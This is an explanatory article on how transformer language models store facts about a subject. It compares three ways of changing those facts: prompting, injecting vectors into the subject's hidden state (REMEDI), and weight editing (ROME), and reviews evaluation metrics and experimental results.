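# Injecting facts into a language model's representation of a subject, compared with prompting and weight editing

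## Where a language model holds facts about a subject, and three places to change them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training on large amounts of text gives it facts as well as grammar. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the unfinished sentence "Miles Davis plays the", and the model's most probable next word is "trumpet". Miles Davis is the subject of this fact, and playing the trumpet is an attribute, or property, of the subject. The unfinished sentence doesn't mention a trumpet, so the prediction must come from training. Such a link between a subject and an attribute is called a prior association.

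People may want a different continuation because facts change after training ends and training text contains errors. A user may be writing about the London Bridge in Lake Havasu City, Arizona, while the model keeps describing the one in London. Researchers also change facts to study the network, because if altering one part changes one fact, that part probably had something to do with the fact.

The change can go in three places. A prefix prompt states the new fact in words before the text the model must continue. A representation injection leaves the text unchanged and adds a vector to the numbers the network computes for the subject's name. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) introduced REMEDI, a method that learns to make such vectors from sentences. A weight edit permanently changes the network's parameters. To see why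 these methods should behave differently, it helps to know roughly how the network gets from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet".

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

These models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We can treat "Miles Davis plays the" as four tokens, one per word, though a rarer name such as Pietro Mennea takes four tokens by itself. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J has 28 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48; both were used in much of the early research. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, so the hidden states for "Miles Davis plays the" form a grid with one column per token and one row per layer.

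Each layer updates a hidden state by addition:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $i$ is the token's position, $\ell$ is the layer, $a$ is the output of the layer's attention block, and $m$ is the output of its feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Only attention carries information between positions, and only from earlier positions to later ones, so the state at "Davis" can draw on "Miles" but not on "plays". An attention block consists of several heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, mixes their hidden states in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the mix. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers think of this as a lookup, in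 which the first matrix responds to a pattern (such as "this is Miles Davis") and the second outputs something associated with it.

The model computes its next-word probabilities from a single vector, the last token's hidden state at the last layer. In the example, that token is "the", which has nothing to do with jazz, so the information that makes "trumpet" likely has to come from earlier tokens through attention.

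### How the answer reaches the last token

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the most influential account of how a fact gets from the subject's name to the model's prediction, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took about 1,200 queries each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model answered correctly, and disabled parts of the computation to see how the predictions changed. In their account, the MLPs of the early layers first add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at "Davis", the last token of the subject's name. Information about the relation, "plays the", then moves to the last position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use that information to extract the attribute that completes the sentence.

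This location makes sense because "Davis" is the first position that can draw on the whole name. It cannot draw on "plays the", which comes later, so the early layers cannot select the relevant attribute, and the vector has to support an answer to any question that might follow. The subject representation is the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, at a given layer, and every injection targets it.

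Geva and colleagues first used attention knockout. They set to zero all attention from the last position to the subject's tokens within a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J), and moved the window up through the network. In the middle-to-upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45%, but at lower layers. They therefore concluded that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

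One way to see what a subject representation contains is to apply the model's output step to it early, as if it came from the last layer, and read off the fifty highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana, the American football player, the list in GPT-J includes "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The share of these fifty tokens that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject climbs to nearly 50% at the last subject token, well above other positions. The starting vectors of the subject's tokens reach only 19.3% in GPT-2 XL, even using the best token of each name, so the layers after them add most of the attributes. Cancelling the early MLPs at the last subject token, ten layers at a time, reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

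The evidence for extraction is somewhat weaker. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL queries, at least one attention block gave the last position an update whose top-scoring token was the final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. The attention figure dropped to 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the subject. The heads do more than copy the most prominent item, since the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject representation before a head raised it to first. The account still does not describe roughly three queries in ten. Reading hidden states through the output step is also only an approximation, and it is least reliable in the early layers.

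Both of those models are old and small. Choe, Cho and colleagues later ran similar tests on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). The GPT and Llama families fit the early-MLP account. In models built on Qwen, attention blocks in the earliest layers contribute more than the MLPs, though still at the last subject token. This difference matters more for weight editing, which requires choosing a block to change, than for injection, which adds to the hidden state regardless of which block contributed the information.

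Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, raise a problem that affects injection. They froze the subject's hidden states at their value in one layer, copied that value into every higher layer, and looked for the lowest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average it was layer 4.61 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7.97 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, which agrees with early enrichment. But when they kept the copied value and filled the layers below it with the states of a different subject, the model answered wrongly in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56% in Qwen. Later positions evidently read some of the information they need from the subject's lower layers. In about four cases out of five, they also found a second, deeper set of layers that could produce the same answer. A vector added at one layer may therefore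 be counteracted by traces of the old fact elsewhere in the network.

### One change, made in three places

Suppose someone wants the model to continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar".

With a prefix prompt, the input becomes "Miles Davis plays the guitar. Miles Davis plays the". The grid gains columns, but the network's parameters don't change. Because each token can attend to earlier ones, the second "Davis" can now draw on "guitar", and so can the final "the", without going through "Davis". *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines both routes in four models of seven to eight billion parameters, using sentences such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", and finds that most queries use both. The paper tests only years, and only in English, but attention reaches back in the same way to any sentence placed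 in front. A prompt therefore also changes the subject representation, along with the representations of the tokens after it.

A representation injection keeps the grid at its original size. At one chosen layer, a few lines of code replace the hidden state $h$ at "Davis" with $h + d$, where $d$ is the edit direction, a vector that encodes "plays the guitar". Everything computed from that cell, including what later attention heads read from "Davis", depends on the altered vector. The cells below it keep their old values.

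A weight edit changes the hidden state indirectly, by altering the function that computes it, so the network produces a different representation of the subject whenever the name comes up. ROME, introduced by Meng, Bau and colleagues in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), does this by rewriting one MLP matrix. The effect still appears in much the same place. *SUIT* (2025), a paper on more precise weight editing, compared several editors and found that they generally disturb the hidden states most at the last token of the subject's name.

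| | Prefix prompt | Representation injection | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input, which gains tokens | One hidden state | The parameters that compute hidden states |
| How long it lasts | As long as the sentence stays in the context | One run | Until someone restores the old weights |
| Who decides when it applies | Whoever writes the prompt, each time | Whoever runs the model, each time the subject comes up | The editor, once, on behalf of every later user |
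| Access it needs | Text input only | Reading and writing hidden states during a run | Writing to the parameters |

The third row has the largest practical consequences. Hernandez, Li and Andreas object to weight edits because an edit applies globally, so users cannot turn it on for one text and off for another. A model edited to place London Bridge in Arizona will place it there for a tourist in London too. Injection avoids this, but a person or program has to detect when the subject comes up, find the last token of its name and apply the vector there. If the text refers to Davis only as "the trumpeter from Alton", a program that searches for his name will not apply the vector.

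The last row often decides the choice, because a customer who reaches a closed model over the internet can usually only write a prompt. For those who can choose freely, *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) recommends changing weights for global and persistent changes, prompting for quick and exploratory ones, and changing hidden states for temporary or conditional ones. The paper bases this on earlier studies, mostly about behaviour and style, and includes no new comparison.

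### Injection and activation steering

Ostermann and colleagues write about activation steering, a broader family of techniques that uses the same arithmetic. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the standard form as $\tilde{h}_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ its strength and $t$ a position in the generated text. Steering is usually used to change a model's tone or behavior. For instance, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) adds a vector for a style such as joy at every generated token and in all layers. A well-known early example added the difference between the hidden states for "Love" and "Hate" to shift the sentiment of the output.

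A style vector for joy, added everywhere, should make the text more cheerful whatever its subject. An edit direction for "plays the guitar", by contrast, is added only at "Davis", and a sentence about Dizzy Gillespie in the same text should still end with "trumpet". Success at changing style is weak evidence of success at editing facts, because a style vector never has to replace one particular fact while leaving related facts unchanged.

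### Five measures of an edit

Most experiments on changing facts use the same set of scores. Four of them come from Meng and colleagues, who built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that each pair a true fact with a false one to replace it. Efficacy is the share of cases in which the new value is more probable than the old one after the edit, such as $P(\text{guitar}) > P(\text{trumpet})$. This test is lenient, because a model that gives "guitar" 2%, "trumpet" 1% and "piano" 60% passes it. In GPT-J, 16.3% of cases pass without any edit.

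The neighbourhood score is based on prompts about similar subjects for which the old value is true and should remain so. After the edit to Davis, for example, the model should still favour "trumpet" over "guitar" as the completion of "Dizzy Gillespie plays the". Meng and colleagues count the share of such prompts on which the model favours the old value. Unedited GPT-J scores only 83.0% by that count, so an edited model should be compared with 83%, not 100%. Hernandez, Li and Andreas instead describe the score in terms of how often predictions about neighbours change. By that description, any method that leaves other subjects untouched automatically scores 100%.

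Consistency measures how similar the model's longer passages about the subject are to reference texts about other subjects that have the new attribute. The score is based on shared words, with more weight for rare ones (TF-IDF), so a passage about Davis that mentions frets and chords scores higher than one that mentions a mouthpiece.

The fluency score falls when generated text becomes repetitive. It is a weighted average of the entropy, $-\sum_k f(k)\log_2 f(k)$, of two-word and three-word sequences, where $f(k)$ is the frequency of sequence $k$. Unedited GPT-J scores about 622. When one weight editor was used to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the edited model produced a lower-scoring kind of output, a sentence that trailed off into "medicine medicine medicine".

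Hernandez, Li and Andreas added essence, which measures how well an edit preserves the model's general description of the subject. The model completes "Miles Davis is" before and after the edit, and the score is the word similarity of the two completions, again by TF-IDF. Essence falls if, for example, an edit that gives Davis a guitar also makes the model describe him as a flamenco player from Seville instead of an American jazz musician. The model samples randomly from the most likely words, so two completions would differ even without an edit, and the score means little unless compared with another method's.

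## Giving an occupation to an unfamiliar name: how REMEDI works

GPT-J sometimes fails to make proper use of a sentence placed just before its prediction. Hernandez and colleagues gave it the text "Anita's legal office serves the lower Eastern Shore including Accomack and Northampton counties", then a blank line, then "Anita has the occupation of". The model continued with "a Licensed Practical Nurse", then wrote in the next sentence that she had been practicing law for over 30 years. The information about law evidently influenced that later sentence, but it did not determine the occupation.

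They call this a failure of context integration because the prompt contains the relevant information but the model's prediction doesn't reflect it. An unfamiliar first name isolates the problem well. GPT-J learned no facts about this Anita in training, so no strong prior association competes with the prompt, whereas one does for London Bridge. At most, the name has weak associations, such as with the jobs that women hold in the training text.

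REMEDI corrects the prediction without new information. It turns the sentence about the legal office into a vector and adds that vector to the hidden state at "Anita". GPT-J then continues with "attorney" and lists her bar memberships.

### From a sentence to an edit direction

The whole edit is one line of arithmetic:

$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

Here $h_{\text{entity}}$ is the subject representation (the paper calls a subject an "entity"), $h_{\text{attr}}$ is a vector representing the attribute, and $z$ is the vector that replaces $h_{\text{entity}}$. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are learned during training. The edit direction is $d = W h_{\text{attr}} + b$.

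To get the attribute vector, REMEDI runs the biographical sentence through GPT-J and averages the hidden states of the tokens after the name, at the layer where it will make the edit. For Anita, those tokens begin "legal office serves the lower Eastern Shore". The average gives "Accomack" as much weight as "legal", so $W$ has to pick out the part relevant to her occupation. $W$ also has to convert that part into a form that works at the position of a name, because GPT-J computed the hidden state at "office" to predict what comes next, not to describe a person.

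GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so $W$ has about 16.8 million, less than 0.3% of the model's six billion parameters. The same $W$ and $b$ are used for every name and every sentence in a dataset, so a new sentence needs only one run of the model and one multiplication, with no further training. A limitation of the formula is that $d$ depends on the sentence and not on the subject. Anita and Dennis therefore receive the same vector from the same attribute text, whatever the model already associates with either name.

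### An example in two dimensions

A small case shows how adding a vector can change the answer. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that hidden states have only two entries, $(x, y)$, and that the layers above the edit boil down to two scores:

$$\text{nurse} = x + y \qquad\qquad \text{attorney} = -x + y$$

Let the hidden state at "Anita" be $(1, 2)$. Nurse scores 3 and attorney scores 1. The softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, gives nurse 88% and attorney 12%.

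Now let the averaged attribute vector be $h_{\text{attr}} = (2, 1)$, and let training have produced

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $W h_{\text{attr}} = (-3, 1)$, and adding $b$ gives $d = (-3, 0)$. The edited hidden state is $z = (1, 2) + (-3, 0) = (-2, 2)$. Nurse now scores 0 and attorney scores 4, so attorney has a probability of 98%.

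Adding $h_{\text{attr}}$ directly, without $W$ and $b$, would have produced $(3, 3)$. That scores 6 for nurse and 0 for attorney, which is worse than no edit. The vector contains information about the law office, but not in the coordinates that these two scores depend on.

The limitation of a fixed $d$ also applies here. If a subject has a strong link to nursing, at $(5, 2)$, the edit moves her to $(2, 2)$, where nurse still scores higher, 4 to 0.

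### Why a classifier does not supply the direction

An obvious shortcut would be to look for the direction that distinguishes lawyers from everyone else. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property off hidden states. Hernandez and colleagues write the natural candidate as

$$P(\text{subject has the attribute}) = \sigma\big(b + h_{\text{entity}} \cdot (W h_{\text{attr}})\big)$$

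where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe tells lawyers from nurses reliably, it seems that adding the direction it found should turn a nurse into a lawyer.

This can fail because the probe's training doesn't involve the layers above. The probe can learn any direction that correlates with being a lawyer, whether or not the rest of the network uses it. In the invented example, suppose lawyers tend to have a larger $y$ than nurses. A probe would learn the direction $(0, 1)$ and classify people well. But the model adds $y$ equally to both scores, so adding $(0, 3)$ to Anita gives $(1, 5)$, with scores of 6 and 4, and the probability of nurse stays at 88%.

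In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) show that a property can be easy for a probe to detect but contribute little to the output. They represented web biographies as vectors and trained classifiers to predict each person's profession. Then they removed gender by training a linear classifier to detect it, deleting the direction that classifier used, and repeating this up to 300 times. Accuracy on professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2% with vectors from the language model BERT, but rose from 78.2% to 80.1% with vectors that only recorded which words occur. Gender did have some influence, since the gap in accuracy between men and women narrowed. These results also concern classifiers, not text generation. The removal took many rounds because one property can be spread over many directions, and deleting the one a probe finds leaves the others in place.

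REMEDI therefore trains $W$ and $b$ on what the model predicts after the edit.

### The three losses

Each training record has four parts: a text such as "John went to work at", the position of the subject in it, an attribute such as "plays the oboe", and a target completion such as "the concert hall". REMEDI computes $z$, replaces the hidden state at "John" with it, and runs the remaining layers to get probabilities for the next word. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce a loss calculated from these probabilities. The gradients, which show how each adjustment would change the loss, pass back through GPT-J's own weights, but those weights stay frozen.

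The target loss rewards the new completion:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tgt}}(z) = -\log p(x_n = t_{\text{tgt}} \mid x_{1:n-1},\, h_{\text{entity}} = z)$$

In the two-dimensional example, this term falls from $-\ln 0.12 \approx 2.1$ before the edit to $-\ln 0.98 \approx 0.02$ after it. The term makes $d$ a direction that the model uses, because a vector like $(0, 3)$, which satisfies a probe but doesn't change the prediction, doesn't reduce it.

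The target loss doesn't distinguish between the words that lose probability, so an old fact can stay likely. The prior loss pushes it down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}(z) = \log p(x_n = t_{\text{prior}} \mid x_{1:n-1},\, h_{\text{entity}} = z)$$

For London Bridge, $t_{\text{prior}}$ would be a completion that places it in London. Unlike the target loss, which can't go below zero, this loss has no lower bound, so it keeps falling as the old answer goes from unlikely to nearly impossible. Weighting it too heavily would reward damaging changes that serve no purpose. Unfamiliar people have no old fact to remove, so Hernandez and colleagues leave the term out for occupations.

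With these two terms alone, training could settle on a vector that makes the target likely everywhere. The model would output "attorney" after "Anita has the occupation of", but also after "Anita has". The KL loss discourages this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(z) = \sum_{x_i \neq x_{\text{entity}}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<i},\, h_{\text{entity}} = z)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

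The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The sum covers the tokens between the name and the point where the target should appear. With the arguments in this order, the penalty is heaviest where the edited model gives high probability to a word that is very unlikely under the unedited model, such as "attorney" appearing too early.

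Results from a related method show how much this term matters. *Editing Knowledge Representation of Language Model via Rephrased Prefix Prompts* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compresses a sentence into three learned vectors and places them in front of the prompt, with a similar KL term in training. Setting that term's weight to zero reduced GPT-J's fluency score on the biography task from 627 to 379, which means the text became very repetitive. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.0%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

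The complete loss adds the three with adjustable weights:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{tgt}}(z) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}(z) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(z)$$

Hernandez and colleagues set $\lambda_1 = 0$ for occupations. For the CounterFact dataset, where the edit must replace an old fact, they use $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$.

### The experiment on biographies

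The test material comes from *Bias in Bios*, for which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short biographies from the web to study gender bias in programs that predict people's occupations. They searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and used the title as the label. The 28 occupations range in size from professor, with 118,400 biographies, to rapper, with 1,406. *Null It Out* used biographies from the same collection.

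Since the first sentence of a biography often reveals the occupation, Hernandez and colleagues used the second sentence of more than three words. They shortened every name to the first name, removed titles such as "Dr.", and put a phrase like "About Joy:" in front of sentences that contained no name. They then drew 5,000 biographies at random for training and another 5,000 for testing.

Some of these sentences contain little information about the person's occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues illustrate their task with an invented nurse, Nancy Lee. The second sentence of her biography contains only the fact that she graduated from Lehigh University with honours. No method could identify her as a nurse from that sentence except by luck, so perfect accuracy can't be expected.

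The model ranks the 28 occupations by their probability after "[Name] has the occupation of", and its answer counts as correct if the person's true occupation ranks first. Hernandez and colleagues ran the test with and without the biographical sentence in the prompt, and in each case with and without the vector. When the sentence is included, the name appears twice, and they add the vector at the last token of the second mention. They trained the editor only on the short prompt, so the combination of sentence and vector did not occur in training.

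They chose layer 12 after training a separate editor for each layer of GPT-J and comparing the editors on 1,000 held-out records. Early and middle layers did about equally well. At layer 12, the edit directions are much shorter than the hidden states at these names, which have an average length above 1,500.

They repeated the experiment on GPT2-XL, which is smaller than GPT-J, and on Llama-2-13b, which has about twice as many parameters as GPT-J. The results were as follows.

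| Model | Sentence in the prompt? | Accuracy without REMEDI | Accuracy with REMEDI | Fluency without REMEDI | Fluency with REMEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Yes | .079 | .084 | 560.1 | 539.8 |
| GPT2-XL | No | .01 | .27 | 646.6 | 554.7 |
| GPT-J | Yes | .55 | .71 | 593.3 | 593.2 |
| GPT-J | No | .05 | .66 | 662.2 | 656.9 |
| Llama-2-13b | Yes | .71 | .72 | 491.3 | 457.1 |
| Llama-2-13b | No | .04 | .64 | 625.7 | 599.5 |

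Given only a first name, GPT-J picks the right occupation from 28 options 5% of the time, close to the 3.6% expected from random guessing. Adding the sentence as a vector raises accuracy to 66%, while adding the same sentence to the prompt as text raises it to only 55%. Using both gives 71%, and fluency hardly changes in either case.

In one of the successes, the sentence describes Emily's work on pediatric limb trauma and limb reconstruction. GPT-J identified her as a physical therapist from the text alone and as a surgeon with the vector.

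### How much comes from the labelled examples

REMEDI's $W$ and $b$ were trained on 5,000 biographies labeled with the correct answers, while prompting involved no training. Some of REMEDI's advantage must come from those labels.

Part of the rise from 5% to 66% may reflect how common some jobs are rather than information taken from the sentence. Professors make up about 30% of the full dataset, and presumably a similar share of the random sample. An edit direction that ignored the sentence and always promoted "professor" would therefore score around 30% without any text in the prompt. A constant vector could thus produce roughly the first 25 points of the rise, while the remaining 36 or so require the sentence. The frequency of common occupations could also account for some of the rise from 55% to 71%.

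The rest of the learning is in $W$. When the prompt contains only a first name, the vector is the only useful input, and $W$ has to map averaged hidden states to whatever makes the right job title likely. Training $W$ this way is close to training an occupation classifier that uses the upper layers of GPT-J as its output stage. The ordinary classifiers in *Null It Out* reached 78 to 81%, but they were given everything after the first sentence and had about 255,000 training biographies. Hernandez and colleagues do not report how well a classifier would do on the same 5,000 averaged vectors. Without that figure, it is hard to know how much of the 66% comes from the model's use of a fact about Anita and how much from a good mapping from sentences to job titles.

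A prompt can also include labelled examples. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, tested this on an easier version of the task, where the prompt contains the whole biography, including the first sentence. GPT-J scored 72.8% with the biography alone and 73.0% with three worked examples placed before it. Three examples are far fewer than 5,000, but 5,000 biographies would not fit in GPT-J's prompt. A trained editor can learn from that many, which is a real advantage over prompting a model of this kind, but the advantage comes from training and not specifically from injection.

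One result is evidence against the view that $W$ is only a classifier. The editor was trained on prompts without the biographical sentence, yet it still helped when the prompt included that sentence. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model represents facts from its training and facts from its prompt in a common form. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but it could also occur if the vector simply pushed the prediction toward one job title strongly enough to outweigh the effect of the text.

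### A repair for models that make poor use of a prompt?

On Llama-2-13b, the edit's benefit almost disappears when the sentence is already in the prompt. Accuracy rises from .71 to .72, about the sampling error expected with 5,000 test cases, and fluency drops from 491.3 to 457.1. The edit is probably not worth making in this model if the user can put the sentence in the prompt.

GPT-J with REMEDI also reaches .71, though it needs the vector to do so, while Llama-2-13b needs only the text. The most likely explanation is that a single second sentence supports about this level of accuracy and no more. If so, adding REMEDI to a prompt compensates for a model's poor use of that prompt, and becomes less useful as models improve. Hernandez and colleagues partly concede this. They note that the prompts in their paper "mostly work out of the box, without REMEDI" in GPT-4, then one of the strongest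 models, but add that such failures persist in strong models, where they come from more complicated prompts and take subtler forms.

With the sentence in the prompt, GPT2-XL scored 7.9%, the lowest of the three models. It had the most room to improve, but adding the vector raised its score by only half a percentage point. Without the sentence, the vector raised its score from 1% to 27%. Adding the sentence therefore undid most of the vector's gain, which suggests that the vector can repair a failed prompt only if the model can combine the vector with the text. The 7.9% baseline may be inaccurate, however, since Cai and colleagues got 57.9% from GPT2-XL with a biographical sentence in the prompt.

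The gain from injection shrinks only when the sentence is in the prompt. Without the sentence, injection raised Llama-2-13b's score from .04 to .64, almost as high as GPT-J's. The vector can still replace the sentence in a better model, even when using both together doesn't help.

#### Newer models and attention steering

Models of the Llama-2 generation are now old, but more recent small models still mispredict occupations from biographies. Li, Niu and colleagues (*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, 2026) and Ge, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-Δ*, 2026) tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Their prompts contain the whole biography. Later sentences about the person's career distract the model, but the first sentence usually states the occupation, so the task is easier than the one-sentence version and the scores are not comparable with those in the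 table. Even so, the base models were right in only 76 to 91% of cases. Ge and colleagues report scores of 82 to 91% for versions further trained to follow instructions. Neither paper covers the largest current models, so these figures don't show whether those models have the same problem.

Both papers fix the failure by making the model give more weight to the right part of the prompt, without editing its representation of the name. Zhang and colleagues introduced this approach, called attention steering, in 2023. The user marks a passage, here the first sentence. At selected attention heads, the program multiplies the attention on all other tokens by 0.01, then rescales the weights to sum to one. On full biographies, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 72.8% to 95.0% and LLaMA-7B's from 87.4% to 95.3%.

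The size of the gain again depends partly on labelled data. Zhang and colleagues chose the heads by testing each one on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, including the biographies. When they left the biographies out of that selection, GPT-J reached only 80.8%. The 2026 methods need less data. They adjust the vectors that determine which tokens a head attends to, and they learn the adjustment from 100 synthetic pairs of questions and texts. Ge and colleagues report 90 to 93% for the base models, a gain of 12 to 13 points for the smaller Qwen3 models and about one point for the largest Gemma. Just putting asterisks around the sentence gained one to six points.

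Attention steering can also make a model perform worse. Li and colleagues found that the 2023 method lowered Gemma 3 4B's score from 89.9% to 82.6%. It also requires someone to mark the right passage, although Ge and colleagues recovered 88% of the gain on one model by using a search program to choose it.

These results help explain what went wrong with Anita. If GPT-J can reach 95% when its attention is steered to the right sentence, much of its difficulty lies in weighting the text rather than understanding it, and changing the subject representation is only one possible remedy. But attention steering cannot help when the prompt lacks the sentence. Injection makes its largest difference in that case, although a user who controls the prompt could add the sentence instead.

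### Wrong, partial and repetitive edits

Hernandez and colleagues list three ways REMEDI fails on unfamiliar names. For Joy, a faculty member in two university programs, GPT-J output "professor of psychology, professor of sociology, professor of anthropology" and kept listing disciplines without stopping. The edited model described Mason, a dental school graduate, as an attorney with a law degree from Michigan. Ronald writes a column about the Civil War and has published a book of portraits of Union soldiers, but the edited model called him a professor of psychology in Santa Barbara. They class this as a partial edit because "professor" is right but the field should be history.

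The REMEDI paper describes wrong edits like Mason's as rare but doesn't count them. The accuracies give a rough idea of how common they are. With the vector in place, GPT-J still ranks some other occupation above the true one for 29% of people when the sentence is in the prompt, and for 34% when it isn't. Some of those sentences contain too little information for anyone to identify the occupation, but one that mentions a dental school contains enough.

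Ronald's case follows from how REMEDI is trained. The target in each record is a single standard job title, such as "professor", so the loss doesn't reward preserving the field, the city or the book. $W$ can discard anything in the sentence that doesn't help to choose among 28 titles, and the model then fills in the rest with plausible but invented details. Similarly, the edited model gets Anita's job of "attorney" right but makes her a member of the Texas and Dallas bar associations, though her office serves the Eastern Shore. A sentence in the prompt at least leaves every word available for later tokens to attend to.

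Hernandez and colleagues suspect that some of the repetition comes from GPT-J itself, because they also saw it when they put the sentence in the prompt and made no edit. They suggest that using more training data, or editing a different layer or several layers, might reduce the errors.

### The data that REMEDI needs

Hernandez and colleagues name the need for training examples as REMEDI's main limitation. It requires thousands of records from the relevant domain, each with a prompt, a subject, an attribute and a target word. These are easy to assemble for 28 standard job titles, because the dataset already has the labels, but it would be harder for attributes that have no short list of possible consequences, such as a person's temperament.

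Each model also needs its own editor, because $W$ maps between the hidden states of one network at one layer. The released code, *REMEDI*, by Hernandez, Li and Andreas, trains editors for several GPT-type models. According to its instructions, however, GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, is too big for most single graphics processors when they must also store the gradients. Applying a finished vector takes almost no extra computation, but training the editor requires a backward pass through the model for every training example. Prompting avoids this training because it requires only the sentence.

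## Overwriting a fact about a famous subject

GPT-J has much more to override when the subject is Versace than when it is an unfamiliar Anita, because its training text places the fashion house in Milan. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J a sentence stating that London surrounds the company's headquarters, then had it complete a second sentence about what surrounds them. The model continued with restaurants in the centre of Milan. When they removed the first sentence and added a REMEDI vector at the company's name, GPT-J listed the Grosvenor House, the Berkeley and the Savoy, all London hotels.

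The mathematician Leonhard Euler is a similar case. When the prompt included a sentence giving Euler's field as opera, GPT-J still described him as the most prolific mathematician of the 18th century. With the vector, it described him as an opera composer born in Venice and educated in Rome. Prompting sometimes works, however. When a sentence in the prompt placed the Kingdom of the Netherlands in Antarctica, GPT-J's output kept that location and added that the country belongs to the Antarctic Treaty System.

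### The experiment on CounterFact

Hernandez and colleagues measured how often each method works using CounterFact, the dataset of paired true and false facts. One record changes Megan Rapinoe's sport from soccer to tennis. They trained REMEDI on 5,000 records and tested it on another 5,000. The sentence that tests the new fact is worded differently from the one that supplies it, so a model can't pass just by repeating the text it was given.

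Unlike the occupation experiment, this one uses all three losses in training. It also applies the edit at layer 1 instead of layer 12, because early layers consistently did better on this dataset. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that REMEDI has to act early to override what the model learned in training. This fits the account in which early MLPs add a subject's attributes to its hidden state, since at layer 1 most of those attributes have not yet been added and the later layers build on the edited vector. An early edit also leaves fewer unedited layers below it from which later tokens might read the old fact.

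They compared REMEDI with a prefix prompt, the weight editor ROME and two other methods. Replacement swaps the name for that of a subject that already has the new attribute, such as Harrods for Versace, and leaves the model alone. Fine-tuning continues training on the new fact. These are the results for GPT-J:

| Method | Efficacy | Essence | Consistency | Fluency | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
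| Prefix prompt | 80.2 | 40.5 | 21.6 | 591.4 | 100.0 |
| Replacement | 79.9 | 7.5 | 33.0 | 613.3 | 100.0 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 24.8 | 33.6 | 598.8 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 28.6 | 23.5 | 381.3 | 10.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 27.0 | 43.0 | 620.1 | 79.1 |

REMEDI makes the new value more probable than the old one in 98.2% of cases, and the prefix does so in 80.2%. For comparison, the replacement row shows how often the unedited GPT-J prefers the right value for subjects like Harrods, which really is in London. It does so only 79.9% of the time. Injecting a false fact with REMEDI therefore makes GPT-J prefer it more reliably than the unedited model prefers a true fact of the same kind, while the prefix makes the two about equal.

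The advantage doesn't depend on whether GPT-J ranked the true value above a false one before the edit. It did so in 4,184 of the 5,000 test records, where REMEDI's efficacy was 98.0%, compared with 98.8% on the other 816. The advantage also doesn't depend much on whether the attribute appeared in training. On the 1,689 records with a new attribute, efficacy was 95.5%, compared with 99.5% on the rest, and essence was slightly higher, at 26.5 against 23.9. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the editor overfits the training attributes. However, they matched attributes by exact wording, so a close variant of a training attribute counts as new.

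The results are similar in the other two models. The prefix reaches 84% in both, while REMEDI reaches 97% in GPT2-XL and 98% in Llama-2-13b. On biographies, the gap between the prefix and REMEDI nearly disappeared in Llama-2-13b, but here it remains. Evidently, a prior association makes prompting less effective, and a model's greater ability to use the prompt doesn't fully fix this, at least up to 13 billion parameters.

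### What the subject loses

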